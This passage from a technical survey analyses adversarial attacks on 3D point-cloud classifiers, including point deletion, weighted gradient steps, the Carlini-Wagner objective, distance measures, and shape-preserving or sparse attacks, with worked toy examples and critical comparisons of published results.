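and with the default settings the point's saliency score is s_i = −(∂L/∂r_i) · r_i². A positive score means that moving the point inwards raises the loss, so the point supports the correct class.

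In the toy cloud, the median centre is (0.5, 0.3), which is also the third point. The scores are about 0.12 for (1, 0), −0.07 for (0, 0.6) and zero for (0.5, 0.3). Dropping the highest-scoring point, (1, 0), changes the prediction to B.

Each deletion changes the importance of the remaining points, so Zheng and colleagues drop five points at a time and recompute the scores. Their text correctly describes dropping the points with the highest scores, but the printed pseudocode swaps the labels and drops the lowest. After 200 of the 1,024 points were deleted, accuracy on ModelNet40 was 44.3% for PointNet, 58.5% for PointNet++ and 64.2% for DGCNN. With random deletion, PointNet's accuracy was 87.7%.

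A more direct method for PointNet deletes the points that supply the most channel maxima. Zheng and colleagues found it weaker, with 58.1% accuracy remaining. Counting maxima treats channels that favour the correct class the same as channels that favour a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the gradient for each channel. They multiply it by the gap between the channel's largest and second-largest values, which is how far the maximum would fall without the point, and sum the products for each point. Their PointNet still kept 67.58% accuracy after 200 deletions. The two groups trained separate networks, so these figures don't show which score is better.

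The density of the cloud may affect the drop in accuracy more than the saliency score used to choose which points to remove. Alonso and colleagues removed 100 of 2,048 points (about 5%) by saliency, and PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.95% to 87.88%. Zhang and colleagues removed a slightly smaller share, 40 of 1,024 points, and accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. A denser cloud probably still has points similar to the ones removed.

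Some of the lost accuracy is also not really error, because the original label is arguably no longer correct for some of the clouds left after deletion. The deleted points tend to cluster in one part of the object, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people also see a different object in some of these clouds.

### Unequal steps

According to *PWAVEP* (2026), FGSM and PGD attacks adapted from images often succeed but leave conspicuous outliers detached from the surface. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) attributes the visible distortion to uniform steps. Points in the same cloud move equally far although some matter much more to the prediction, and every cloud gets the same step size although some need far smaller changes than others.

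Their first attack, WAAttack, multiplies each point's step by a weight equal to the length of the point's gradient divided by the largest absolute entry of G. If each step points along the point's own normalised gradient, the weight restores the relative lengths that normalising removed. The result is G multiplied by a single number, which has the same direction as the whole-cloud step from 2019. The objection to uniform steps across points therefore applies to sign steps and per-point steps, but not to gradient attacks in general.

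Liu and colleagues also attributed outliers to unequal lengths. Chen and colleagues' ablation on DGCNN supports both views. Weighting greatly reduced the Chamfer measure and the L2 norm but slightly increased the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other.

WAAttack also adjusts the step size for each cloud, starting from 0.007. After a trial step, it computes the reduction in loss as a share of the initial loss. If the reduction is more than 4%, the step size stays the same. If it is positive but smaller, the next step is 1.6 times as long, and if the loss hasn't fallen, 0.8 times as long.

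The second attack, SubAttack, also selects which points to move. It splits the cloud at random into four subsets, which form 15 non-empty combinations. At every iteration it tries one step on each combination, scores each result by the reduction in loss minus a penalty for distortion, and moves only the points in the best combination.

Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, scaled to a unit cube, with a per-coordinate budget of 0.16 and at most 50 iterations. The table compares their attacks with SI-Adv, an earlier attack designed to preserve the object's shape.

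| Attack | PointNet: success | PointNet: L2 norm | PointNet: time | DGCNN: success | DGCNN: L2 norm | DGCNN: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-Adv | 100% | 0.56 | 0.99 s | 100% | 1.10 | 0.75 s |
| WAAttack | 100% | 0.18 | 0.26 s | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.18 s |
| SubAttack | 100% | 0.16 | 0.98 s | 100% | 0.30 | 0.98 s |

GeoA³ still had a smaller Hausdorff distance on PointNet than either new attack, but it took about 97 seconds per cloud. Trying many combinations takes a long time on slower networks such as CurveNet, where SubAttack took 24 seconds per cloud and WAAttack took 5.

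More subsets reduce the distortion, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added subset. In an ablation on DGCNN, using eight subsets instead of one cut the Chamfer measure from 3.20 to 1.69 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and raised the time from 0.24 to 13.79 seconds. For the default of four subsets, this ablation gives 99.4% success and a Chamfer measure of 2.10, while the main results give 100% and 2.89. The two experiments evidently differed in some setting, so the size of the gain from subsets is uncertain.

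In another ablation, dividing the weights by the L1 norm of the gradient instead of its largest entry reduced attack success on DGCNN from 99.7% to 64.1%. This change shortens every step but keeps the relative weights the same, so the drop is due to step size alone.

The budget of 0.16 did little to keep these changes small. Moving all 3,072 coordinates by 0.16 would give a norm of about 8.9, and SubAttack's average on PointNet was less than 2% of that. Chen and colleagues use a loss that reaches zero once a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's by a chosen margin. The gradient is then zero too, so the points stop moving, usually long before they reach the limit.

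## The Carlini-Wagner objective for point clouds

The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack minimises the size of the change to an input plus a penalty that applies until the classifier assigns the input to the class the attacker chose. It therefore looks for the smallest change that works, whereas an attack with a fixed budget shows only whether some change of a given size fools the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed the attack for images and used it against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. Xiang and colleagues adapted it to point clouds, where it can move existing points, add new ones or add whole clusters.

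### The attack on images

Carlini and Wagner start with an image x, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a target class t. They want to

minimise D(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = t and 0 ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i,

where C(x′) is the predicted class and D is a distance, such as the squared L2 norm of x′ − x. Gradient descent can't handle the first constraint directly, because the predicted class stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that is zero or less when the classifier predicts t and positive otherwise. Of the seven functions they tested, the margin loss worked best:

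f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0).

This is the amount by which the target's logit trails the largest other logit, and it is zero once the target has caught up. The attack then minimises

D(x, x′) + c · f(x′),

where the weight c sets how much misclassification matters relative to distance. An attacker who wants a more confident misclassification can replace the zero in the margin loss with −κ. The loss then keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ.

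The second constraint keeps the pixels valid. An attacker could clip them after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that reuse information from earlier steps, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner used. They write each pixel as

x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

and optimise w_i instead. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w_i gives a valid pixel. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w_i, so the pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the report on a software library of attacks, multiplies the values by a constant before inverting the tanh. After the optimisation, Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to one of 256 levels. Their changes are so small that rounding can spoil them, and they repair the damage by adjusting one pixel at a time.

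### Why the loss uses logits

The margin loss is easier to balance against the distance term than the target's probability is, because its derivative with respect to the gap between the logits stays at 1 until the target catches up. If an attacker instead raised the target's probability until it passed 0.5, softmax would make the gradient tiny while the target was far behind. With two classes and a gap of 14, the target's probability is about one in a million, and so is its derivative with respect to the gap. The attack then needs an enormous c to make progress. As the target catches up, the derivative grows to 0.25, and the same c makes the distance term irrelevant.

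Carlini and Wagner compared the losses on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with target classes picked at random. With the tanh substitution, the probability loss succeeded on 55% of the images and the margin loss on all of them. They describe cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, as the worst of the seven losses, but this is inconsistent with their table, where cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, with an average L2 distortion of 4.35 compared with 3.47 for the margin loss.

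### From pixels to coordinates

Xiang and colleagues keep the margin loss but write the objective for a cloud x and an altered cloud x′ as

f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′).

| Part of the attack | Images | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Margin loss, with optional κ | Margin loss without κ |
| Weight | c, on the loss | λ, on the distance |
| Choice of weight | Binary search | Binary search |
| Valid range | Tanh substitution | No limit on coordinates |
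| Rounding | To 256 levels | None |
| Distance | L2, with separate versions for L0 and L∞ | L2 for moved points, other measures for added ones |

Point coordinates have no fixed range, so the tanh substitution is unnecessary. Dropping it probably doesn't weaken the attack much, because even on images the margin loss did about as well with clipping after each step (an average distortion of 3.41) as with tanh.

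Dividing Xiang and colleagues' objective by λ gives D + (1/λ) · f, so Carlini and Wagner's c equals 1/λ. A large c favours misclassification, while a large λ favours a small change and can make the attack fail. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but made larger changes than necessary. These ranges correspond to λ above 10 and λ below 1. They don't carry over to other classifiers, since a suitable weight depends on the scale of the logits and of the distance. The earlier image attack by Szegedy and colleagues uses c differently, to multiply the distance.

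### The toy classifier with a distance penalty

In the toy classifier, Z_A is the largest x (1) and Z_B is the largest y (0.6). For target B, the margin loss starts at 0.4. Suppose the attacker moves (1, 0) left by a and (0, 0.6) up by b. Until the logits are equal, the objective with the squared L2 distance is

(0.4 − a − b) + λ(a² + b²).

To reach B, a + b must be at least 0.4. The sum of squares is smallest when a = b = 0.2, which gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Moving only one point by 0.4 would give 0.16.

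Whether the attack gets that far depends on λ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = b = 1/(2λ). With λ = 5, each point moves only 0.1, which leaves a margin loss of 0.2, because moving further would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. The points move the 0.2 needed to reach the class boundary only if 1/(2λ) ≥ 0.2, or λ ≤ 2.5. For λ below 2.5, the minimum stays on the boundary, because the margin loss is already zero there and moving further only adds distance. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, the threshold is c = 0.4.

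An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can find it by binary search. At each step, the attacker solves the problem with λ at the midpoint of the current interval, then keeps the upper half if the attack succeeded and the lower half if it failed. The search below starts with λ between 0 and 6.

| Step | λ | Movement of each point | Remaining margin loss | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0 to 3 |
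| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.25 to 3 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 0.190 | 0.019 | 2.25 to 2.625 |
| 5 | 2.4375 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4375 to 2.625 |
| 6 | 2.531 | 0.198 | 0.005 | 2.4375 to 2.531 |

Xiang and colleagues use ten search steps for attacks that move points, which narrows the interval to about 0.006. The search returns the smallest successful change from any step, so the last value of λ doesn't have to succeed.

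Although every λ below 2.5 has the same minimum here, the choice of λ still matters because gradient descent can take a poor route to that minimum when λ is small. If each step is 0.15 times the gradient and λ is 0.1, both points overshoot to about 0.30 on the second step, a total squared displacement of 0.17, and need 12 more steps to drift back to 0.205. With λ = 2, they reach 0.21 on the second step. On a real network, the early overshoot can also lead to a more distant part of the class boundary, from which the optimisation may never return. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest c that succeeds. In their tests, the resulting change was within 5% of that from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

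The toy example also shows a drawback of cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, so moving the points further still lowers it after the class has changed. With λ = 0.5, the minimum for cross-entropy moves each point by about 0.40. The total squared displacement is then 0.32, four times that with the margin loss. The cross-entropy minimum lies on the boundary only when λ is exactly 1.25.

With the margin loss, the attack stops at a tie, where both logits are 0.8. A positive κ moves the attack past the decision boundary. For κ = 0.1, each point has to move 0.25, the distance term rises to 0.125, and λ must be at most 2.

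Xiang and colleagues define their L2 distance with the square root, whereas Carlini and Wagner square the norm. In the toy example, the square root makes the penalty grow in proportion to the movement rather than its square, and the threshold becomes λ = √2 (about 1.41). The points move all the way to the boundary when λ is below this threshold and don't move when it is above.

### Adding independent points

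Xiang and colleagues' second type of attack keeps the original n points and adds k new ones. Max pooling makes this harder than moving points, because extra points can raise a maximum but can't lower it. In the toy example, the attacker can no longer reduce Z_A, so they must raise Z_B from 0.6 to 1. A single point added at (0, 0.6) must move 0.4 to reach (0, 1). Its squared distance is 0.16, twice the total for moving two existing points, and λ must now be at most 1.25.

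In a PointNet without alignment networks, added points also cannot lower any of the 1,024 pooled values. The attacker still has more freedom than in the toy example, because further layers compute the logits from these values, and raising a pooled value can lower the logit of the original class.

Because added points can go anywhere, Xiang and colleagues limit the search with a method they call initialise-and-shift. They copy critical points, because these determine the prediction, then optimise the positions of the copies and discard those that have barely moved.

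The gradient is another reason for this choice. In the toy example, a copy of (0.5, 0.3) is below both maxima, so it has no gradient and never moves. A copy of (0, 0.6) ties for the largest y, and moving it up raises Z_B immediately. But starting at a critical point isn't always enough. A copy of (1, 0) ties for the largest x, but moving it left has no effect because the original point still sets the maximum. Starting with many points makes it more likely that some of them are useful.

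Because the two clouds have different numbers of points, Xiang and colleagues measure the change with either the squared Hausdorff distance or the Chamfer measure. The Hausdorff distance depends only on the added point farthest from the original cloud, while the Chamfer measure averages the squared distances. In their experiments, the attack with the Hausdorff penalty displaced an average of 88 points by more than 0.01, compared with 51 under the Chamfer penalty. But the largest distance from the surface was 0.18 with Hausdorff and 0.42 with Chamfer.

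Both differences follow from the definitions. The Hausdorff distance penalises only the farthest point, so the others can move almost as far without increasing it. The Chamfer measure is an average, so it rises only slightly when a few points move far away and the rest stay put.

Carlini and Wagner had trouble with a similar penalty on images. When they penalised only the largest change to any pixel, gradient descent made little progress because it reduced one large change while another grew. Xiang and colleagues' attack nevertheless succeeded every time with the Hausdorff distance.

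### Clusters and small objects

Scattered points around an object can look like errors. Xiang and colleagues therefore also tried adding one to three compact shapes, which a person might take for separate objects. This limits the attacker to a few small regions of space. The points in each shape also tend to get stuck near their starting positions, so choosing those positions well matters more.

Xiang and colleagues take these positions from the class they want the network to predict. They pick eight random test-set objects of this class and keep the 32 critical points from each that supply the most channel maxima. They then cluster the 256 points with DBSCAN, which groups closely packed points and discards isolated ones. They keep the largest one, two or three clusters and adjust each to 32 points.

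This starts the added points at positions that can already change the prediction. In the toy example, if an object of class B has a critical point at (0, 1.2), adding a point there immediately changes the prediction to B. The optimisation can then move the point to (0, 1), closer to the original cloud. Xiang and colleagues used an aligned version of ModelNet40, which probably helps because a position taken from one object then has a similar meaning on another.

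For clusters S_1, …, S_m and the original object S_0, the objective is

f(x′) + λ · Σ_i [D_far(S_i) + μ · D_C(S_0, S_i)],

where D_far is the largest distance between any two points of a cluster and D_C is the Chamfer measure from the cluster to the object. D_far keeps the cluster compact, while D_C draws it towards the surface. Xiang and colleagues set μ to 0.1 and use a five-step search for λ.

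In the last version of the attack, the added shapes are small aeroplanes. Xiang and colleagues chose aeroplanes to simulate an attacker who flies tiny drones around the object. They shrink an aeroplane from the dataset to three tenths of its size, sample 64 points from it, and place a copy at the centre of each cluster that DBSCAN found. The objective is

f(x′) + λ · Σ_i [D_L2(S_i0, S_i) + μ · D_C(S_0, S_i)],

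where S_i0 is the i-th aeroplane before the attack deforms it. The term D_L2 limits the deformation, and μ is 0.2. There is no penalty for rotating an aeroplane, because Xiang and colleagues assume that its orientation would not arouse suspicion.

### Results against PointNet

The victim model was a PointNet trained on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per cloud scaled to a unit ball. Xiang and colleagues randomly selected 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes and attacked each object once for each of the other nine classes, making 2,250 attacks in total. The table shows the success rate over all attacks and over the 25 attacks for the hardest pair of source and target classes.

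| Attack | All pairs | Hardest combination |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 100% | 100% |
| Adding independent points, Hausdorff or Chamfer | 100% | 100% |
| Adding one cluster | 78.8% | 4% |
| Adding two clusters | 98.2% | 64% |
| Adding three clusters | 99.3% | 80% |
| Adding one aeroplane | 54.6% | 8% |
| Adding two aeroplanes | 93.8% | 20% |
| Adding three aeroplanes | 97.3% | 56% |

The abstract reports a success rate above 99% for all targeted attacks, but no attack that added aeroplanes reached 99%, and among those that added clusters, only the one with three did. Success rates also varied widely between classes. Adding one cluster fooled the network on about four pairs in five on average, but on only one object out of 25 for the hardest combination of classes.

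The attack has no limit on distance, so with a small enough λ the attacker can move the points as far as necessary. The size of the change is therefore more informative than the 100% success rate for moving points. The L2 norm of the change averaged 0.30 over all pairs and 0.47 for the hardest combination. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a norm of 0.30 would move each by about 0.009, but about 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the rest moved no more than 0.03. This pattern fits a network with max pooling, in which many points receive no gradient and the distance penalty holds them in place.

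The iterated whole-cloud attack by Liu, Yu and Su made changes about twice as large on average as those of the C&W attack, even though it had the easier task of causing any misclassification. The comparison is loose because the two groups trained separate networks and attacked different objects, but it is consistent with the aim of the C&W attack, which uses more computation to find a smaller change.

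The clusters and aeroplanes were much easier to notice. Three clusters add 96 points to the cloud, and three aeroplanes add 192. With one cluster, the distance between its farthest points averaged 0.54, more than a quarter of the ball's diameter. With three, it fell to 0.18 because each cluster had to change the classifier's output less. But the clusters didn't get closer to the object. Their average Chamfer measure was 0.14 with one cluster and 0.17 with three. If these values follow the printed definition, which squares the distances, the points of the three clusters typically floated about 0.4 away from the object.

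These results are for a single trained PointNet with no defence. When Xiang and colleagues fed the same clouds to other networks, few of the attacks transferred. Their attacker also writes points directly into the cloud, and they acknowledge that carrying out the attack with independent points in the real world remains an open question.

### The attack as a baseline

Recent papers use the C&W attack as a baseline and as a framework for new attacks. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence paper, cites Xiang and colleagues' work as its example of an attack that adds points. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) describes the adaptations of C&W and FGSM as the early methods for moving points, to which later work added constraints on curvature, symmetry and the surface.

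The supplementary material of *APC* (2026) gives recent settings for the attack. Moving points uses the L2 norm and ten search steps of 500 iterations each. Adding 100 points uses the Chamfer measure with the same number of steps and iterations, while adding three clusters of 32 points uses five search steps. The material also lists GeoA³ as a C&W attack that combines the Chamfer measure, the Hausdorff distance and local curvature, and AdvPC as a C&W attack that uses an L2 distance and two search steps.

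Ten steps of 500 iterations require 5,000 gradient computations per cloud, compared with 10 for Liu and colleagues' iterated attacks. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing c instead of searching for it makes the attack faster. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, do this in their own method, which deforms a cloud by moving the corners of a cage around it. They solve a C&W objective with the weight on the distance fixed at 1. Chen and colleagues keep the margin loss but replace the distance penalty with a hard budget, so they have no λ to search for. Like Tang and colleagues, they mainly study untargeted attacks. For these, the margin loss compares the correct class y with its strongest rival:

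f(x′) = max(Z_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of Z_i(x′), 0).

Xiang and colleagues' attack has a high success rate against other networks as well as PointNet. Tang and colleagues tested it on ModelNet40 under the name 3D-ADV. It succeeded on 100% of clouds against PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and two newer networks, PointMLP and Point Transformer, and on 95.51% against Mamba3D, another recent network. Tang and colleagues tuned every attack for its highest possible success rate, and several others also reached 100%, so they compared the attacks mainly on how natural the altered clouds looked and how well the attacks worked on other networks or defended ones.

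Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, got very different results for PointNet++. The table gives the accuracy after their untargeted white-box attacks on undefended networks, also on ModelNet40. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Network | Adding points | Adding clusters | Moving points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PointNet++ | 84.4% | 15.6% | 80.9% |
| DGCNN | 6.7% | 5.7% | 4.3% |

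The attack that moves points hardly affected PointNet++ here, but it always succeeded in Tang and colleagues' tests. The dataset doesn't explain the difference, because the supplementary material reports nearly the same pattern on ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned real objects, where PointNet++ kept 79.8% accuracy under this attack.

The minimum of the C&W objective may partly explain PointNet++'s high accuracy under the attack. An altered cloud that stops on the class boundary returns to its original class after the slightest disturbance. PointNet++ groups points around sampled centres, and if the sampling starts from a random point, the same cloud can get slightly different logits on a second run. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Jung and colleagues' PGD attack, with a generous budget of 0.5, also left PointNet++ with 48.2% accuracy. Another white-box attack in the same tests,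 which moves points while keeping them close to their neighbours, reduced accuracy to 1.9%, so the high accuracy under the C&W attack is not evidence that PointNet++ was robust.

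## Measuring how much a point cloud has changed

Researchers measure how much a point cloud has changed in several ways, and two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. The choice of measure also affects the attack, because a C&W attack minimises whichever distance its objective contains.

### Four measures and their blind spots

Let X be the original cloud, with n points x_i, and X′ the changed cloud, with n′ points x′_i. The L2 norm compares points in the same row of the two arrays:

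D_L2 = √(Σ_i ‖x′_i − x_i‖²).

The L2 norm of the perturbation requires equal numbers of points and a known correspondence between them. If two points 0.5 apart swap rows, the norm is 0.71, although the shape and PointNet's logits stay the same. A gradient attack won't swap rows, but it can slide two points on a table top into each other's places, with the same result. The norm also ignores direction. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) notes that Lp norms don't encourage points to shift along the surface instead of off it.

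The Chamfer measure ignores row order and looks for the nearest point. Its one-sided form is

D_C(X′, X) = (1/n′) Σ over x′ of min over x of ‖x′ − x‖².

The one-sided Chamfer distance can miss a part that has disappeared, because it only measures how far each changed point is from its nearest original point. In the toy cloud, moving (1, 0) onto (0.5, 0.3) gives a one-sided distance of zero, but the largest x falls to 0.5 and the prediction changes to B. The two-sided form adds the average squared distance from each original point to its nearest changed point, which here is (0.5² + 0.3²)/3, or about 0.11.

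Both forms are poor at detecting stray points. In a cloud of 1,024 points, moving one point by 0.5 gives a one-sided value of 0.25/1,024, or 0.000244. Moving every point by 0.0156 gives the same value, if each point stays nearest its own original position. Under that condition the one-sided Chamfer measure equals D_L2²/n, so the L2 norm can't distinguish the two changes either. The two-sided form gives the stray point about half the value it gives the slight movement of the whole cloud, because the stray point's original position still has close neighbours.

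The Hausdorff distance takes the largest nearest-point distance instead of the average:

D_H(X′, X) = max over x′ of min over x of ‖x′ − x‖.

The Hausdorff distance is 0.5 for the stray point and 0.0156 for the slight movement. Some papers square it, which changes the values but not which of two altered clouds scores higher. The one-sided version misses parts that have been removed, and taking the larger of the distances in the two directions fixes this. The result would still be 0.5 if a hundred points had strayed that far.

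Counting the points that moved ignores how far they moved. Xiang and colleagues count only points farther than a chosen threshold from the original cloud. They report this count but don't optimise it, because it stays constant until a point crosses the threshold and so gives no useful gradient.

The table shows the measures applied to a cloud of 1,024 points. In the last row, 100 points that were spread along a chair leg of length 0.5 all move to an existing point at the top of the leg.

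| Change | L2 norm | One-sided Chamfer (10⁻⁴) | Two-sided Chamfer (10⁻⁴) | One-sided Hausdorff | Rows changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points 0.5 apart swap rows | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One point moves 0.5 off the surface | 0.5 | 2.4 | about 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every point moves 0.0156 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 0.0156 | 1,024 |
| A chair leg collapses | 2.9 | 0 | about 81 | 0 | 100 |

An attack can stay within a limit on average distance by moving only a few points a long way. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) describes one that did this with the average nearest-point distance limited to 30 cm.

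None of these measures detects roughness. If neighbouring points on a flat table top each move 0.0156, one up and the next down, the surface becomes bumpy. If they all move up by that amount, the table only becomes slightly thicker. All of these measures give the two changes the same value.

### Pulling stray points back

To suppress stray points, Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, added a penalty on the distance between each changed point and its k nearest neighbours in the changed cloud. For a point p with neighbours q,

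d_p = (1/k) Σ_q ‖p − q‖², and D_K = (1/n) Σ_p w_p · d_p,

where w_p is 1 if d_p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The full objective is f + 5 · D_C + 3 · D_K, where f is the margin loss and D_C is the one-sided Chamfer measure.

The gradient of D_K depends only on the geometry, with the neighbour lists and the weights w_p held fixed. The gradient of d_p with respect to p is 2(p − m), where m is the average position of the neighbours, so a descent step moves p towards m. The Chamfer term instead moves p towards the nearest original point. Both terms can move points that get no gradient from the classifier because of max pooling.

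The threshold was 1.1 times the standard deviation of all the d_p. As printed, it doesn't include their mean, so in an evenly spaced cloud the penalty could apply to nearly every point. A tight clump of k + 1 points can also move away from the object without any penalty, because each point still has k close neighbours.

Tsai and colleagues attacked PointNet++ with 20 objects from each of six classes. They limited each point's movement to 0.1 and required the target's logit to lead by 15. Untargeted attacks succeeded almost every time. Targeted attacks had an average success rate of 97% when the target was the second most probable class and 72% when it was random, with only 16% for bottles. They suggest that the movement limit was too tight for the hard targets, but that loosening it would make the changes easier for people to see. They don't report results without the neighbour term, so its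 effect can't be separated from that of the other constraints.

### Keeping the curvature

The neighbour term does little about bumps. Suppose a point on a flat patch has neighbours 0.05 away and rises by 0.0156. Its average squared distance to the neighbours grows by only 10%. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, therefore compare the directions to the neighbours with the surface normal. Their attack, GeoA³, estimates the curvature at a point p as

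κ(p) = (1/k) Σ_q |⟨(q − p)/‖q − p‖, n_p⟩|,

where n_p is the unit normal and k is 16. On a flat patch every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so κ is zero. Raising the point by 0.0156 increases κ to 0.30, while raising the whole patch leaves it at zero.

GeoA³ estimates the normal at a point p from its neighbours q. It sums the matrices (q − p)(q − p)ᵀ and takes the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the neighbours spread least. For a changed point p′, it uses the normal at the nearest original point p. The penalty is the average of (κ(p′) − κ(p))² over the changed cloud, so a naturally sharp edge can stay sharp. Its gradient flows through the directions from each changed point to its neighbours, while the original normals stay fixed.

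GeoA³ combines three terms,

two-sided Chamfer + 0.1 · squared one-sided Hausdorff + 1 · curvature,

and sets their overall weight with the C&W search. For the misclassification loss it uses cross-entropy for the target class, which keeps rewarding confidence after the margin loss would have reached zero.

Wen and colleagues attacked PointNet on 25 objects from each of ten classes. Every version succeeded on 100% of them, so the terms cost nothing in raw success. To measure smoothness, they took the average distance of a point's neighbours from its tangent plane and reported the value at the worst point of the cloud. Lower is better:

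| Attack | Worst-point roughness |
|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.177 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 0.160 |
| GeoA³ without the Hausdorff term | 0.159 |
| GeoA³ without the curvature term | 0.106 |
| GeoA³ without the Chamfer term | 0.102 |
| GeoA³ | 0.097 |
| GeoA³ with the margin loss | 0.082 |

The Hausdorff term matters most here, as expected for a score that depends on the worst point. The Hausdorff and curvature terms also help the attack succeed after a filter deletes isolated points. When the filter removed 1% of each cloud, GeoA³ still succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 54% without the curvature term and 25% without the Hausdorff term.

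In the last row of the table, the margin loss gives a smoother cloud, but success after the same filter falls to 79%. Wen and colleagues accepted some extra roughness to get a more confident misclassification.

### Moving within the tangent plane

A penalty discourages movement off the surface but doesn't forbid it. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, instead remove that direction from the gradient. Their attack, SI-Adv, estimates a normal n_i at each point by the same eigenvector method and rotates the point's coordinates so that the third axis lies along n_i. It then sets the third component of the gradient to zero. In the original coordinates, this amounts to replacing the gradient g_i with

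g_i − ⟨g_i, n_i⟩ n_i.

SI-Adv still gets its gradient from the classifier, using an untargeted margin loss. After each step, it limits the change to every coordinate and re-estimates the normals. The published coordinate transformation also shifts each point by adding (p_i · n_i)n_i. This vector should be subtracted to make the third coordinate zero, as intended, because adding it doubles that coordinate.

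The length of the remaining gradient measures how sensitive the classifier is to moving that point along the surface. Huang and colleagues report that moving only the most sensitive 30% of points lowered accuracy by more than 40% on several networks.

Restricting movement to the tangent plane weakens the attack when the most useful direction points off the surface. If the gradient makes an angle of 60 degrees with the tangent plane, the attacker keeps only half its length, and if it lies along the normal, the point can't move at all. The restriction also doesn't keep points exactly on a curved surface. On a chair leg of radius 0.1, a single tangential step of 0.05 around the leg leaves the point about 0.012 outside it. Ten steps of 0.005, with accurate normals recomputed at each step, would leave it only about a tenth as far out. A point near the edge of a table top can also slide off the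 table while staying in its plane.

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, measured these effects on ModelNet40, tuning each attack for its highest success rate. SI-Adv and an ordinary iterated gradient attack both reached 100%. On PointNet, SI-Adv moved more points than the gradient attack (998 compared with 670) but moved them less far, with an L2 norm of 0.78 compared with 1.20 and a Hausdorff distance less than a quarter as large. On Point Transformer, SI-Adv moved the points more in total, with an L2 norm 67% larger than the gradient attack's and a Chamfer measure 78% larger, but its Hausdorff distance was 45% smaller. Nampoothiry and colleagues list slightly lower success rates for SI-Adv, 99.3% on PointNet and 96.1% on DGCNN.

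### Moving fewer points

Tang and colleagues' own attack, sparse cooperative perturbation (SCP), limits how many points move. It first keeps the 256 points with the longest gradients. From these it builds a smaller set one point at a time, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the coordinates. Let A be the part of the Hessian for the points already in the set, C the part for a candidate point, and B the part that links the two. The candidate joins if the smallest eigenvalue of

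C − BᵀA⁻¹B

is greater than −10⁻⁶. Apart from this small tolerance, the test ensures that the loss curves upwards in every direction in which the chosen points can move. SCP then optimises only those points, with the C&W weight search.

Tang and colleagues take upward curvature as a sign that the points cooperate, meaning that moving them together has more effect than the sum of their separate movements, but the mathematics doesn't support this. The inequality they use to define cooperation is the reverse of the one an upward-curving loss satisfies. A loss such as a² + b² also passes their Hessian test, although a and b don't interact. The paper doesn't compare the selected points with an equally large set chosen by gradient length alone, so it is unclear how much the Hessian test contributes.

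SCP succeeded on every cloud against four networks, moving an average of 34 points on PointNet, 62 on DGCNN, 52 on Point Transformer and 49 on Mamba3D. With 1,024 points per cloud, this is about a twentyfold reduction from dense attacks, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. An earlier sparse attack, MiniPert, moved 36 points on PointNet and succeeded on 89% of clouds, with a Hausdorff distance six times that of SCP. On PointNet, SCP took 11.7 seconds, compared with 87.9 seconds for a version that computes the full Hessian.

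Limiting the number of points shows how the measures pull apart. These are the results on PointNet:

| Points moved | Success | L2 norm | Chamfer (10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.449 | 0.878 | 6.060 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.701 | 2.680 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.443 | 0.607 | 1.920 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.476 | 0.795 | 0.908 |
| About 30 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.741 | 0.315 |

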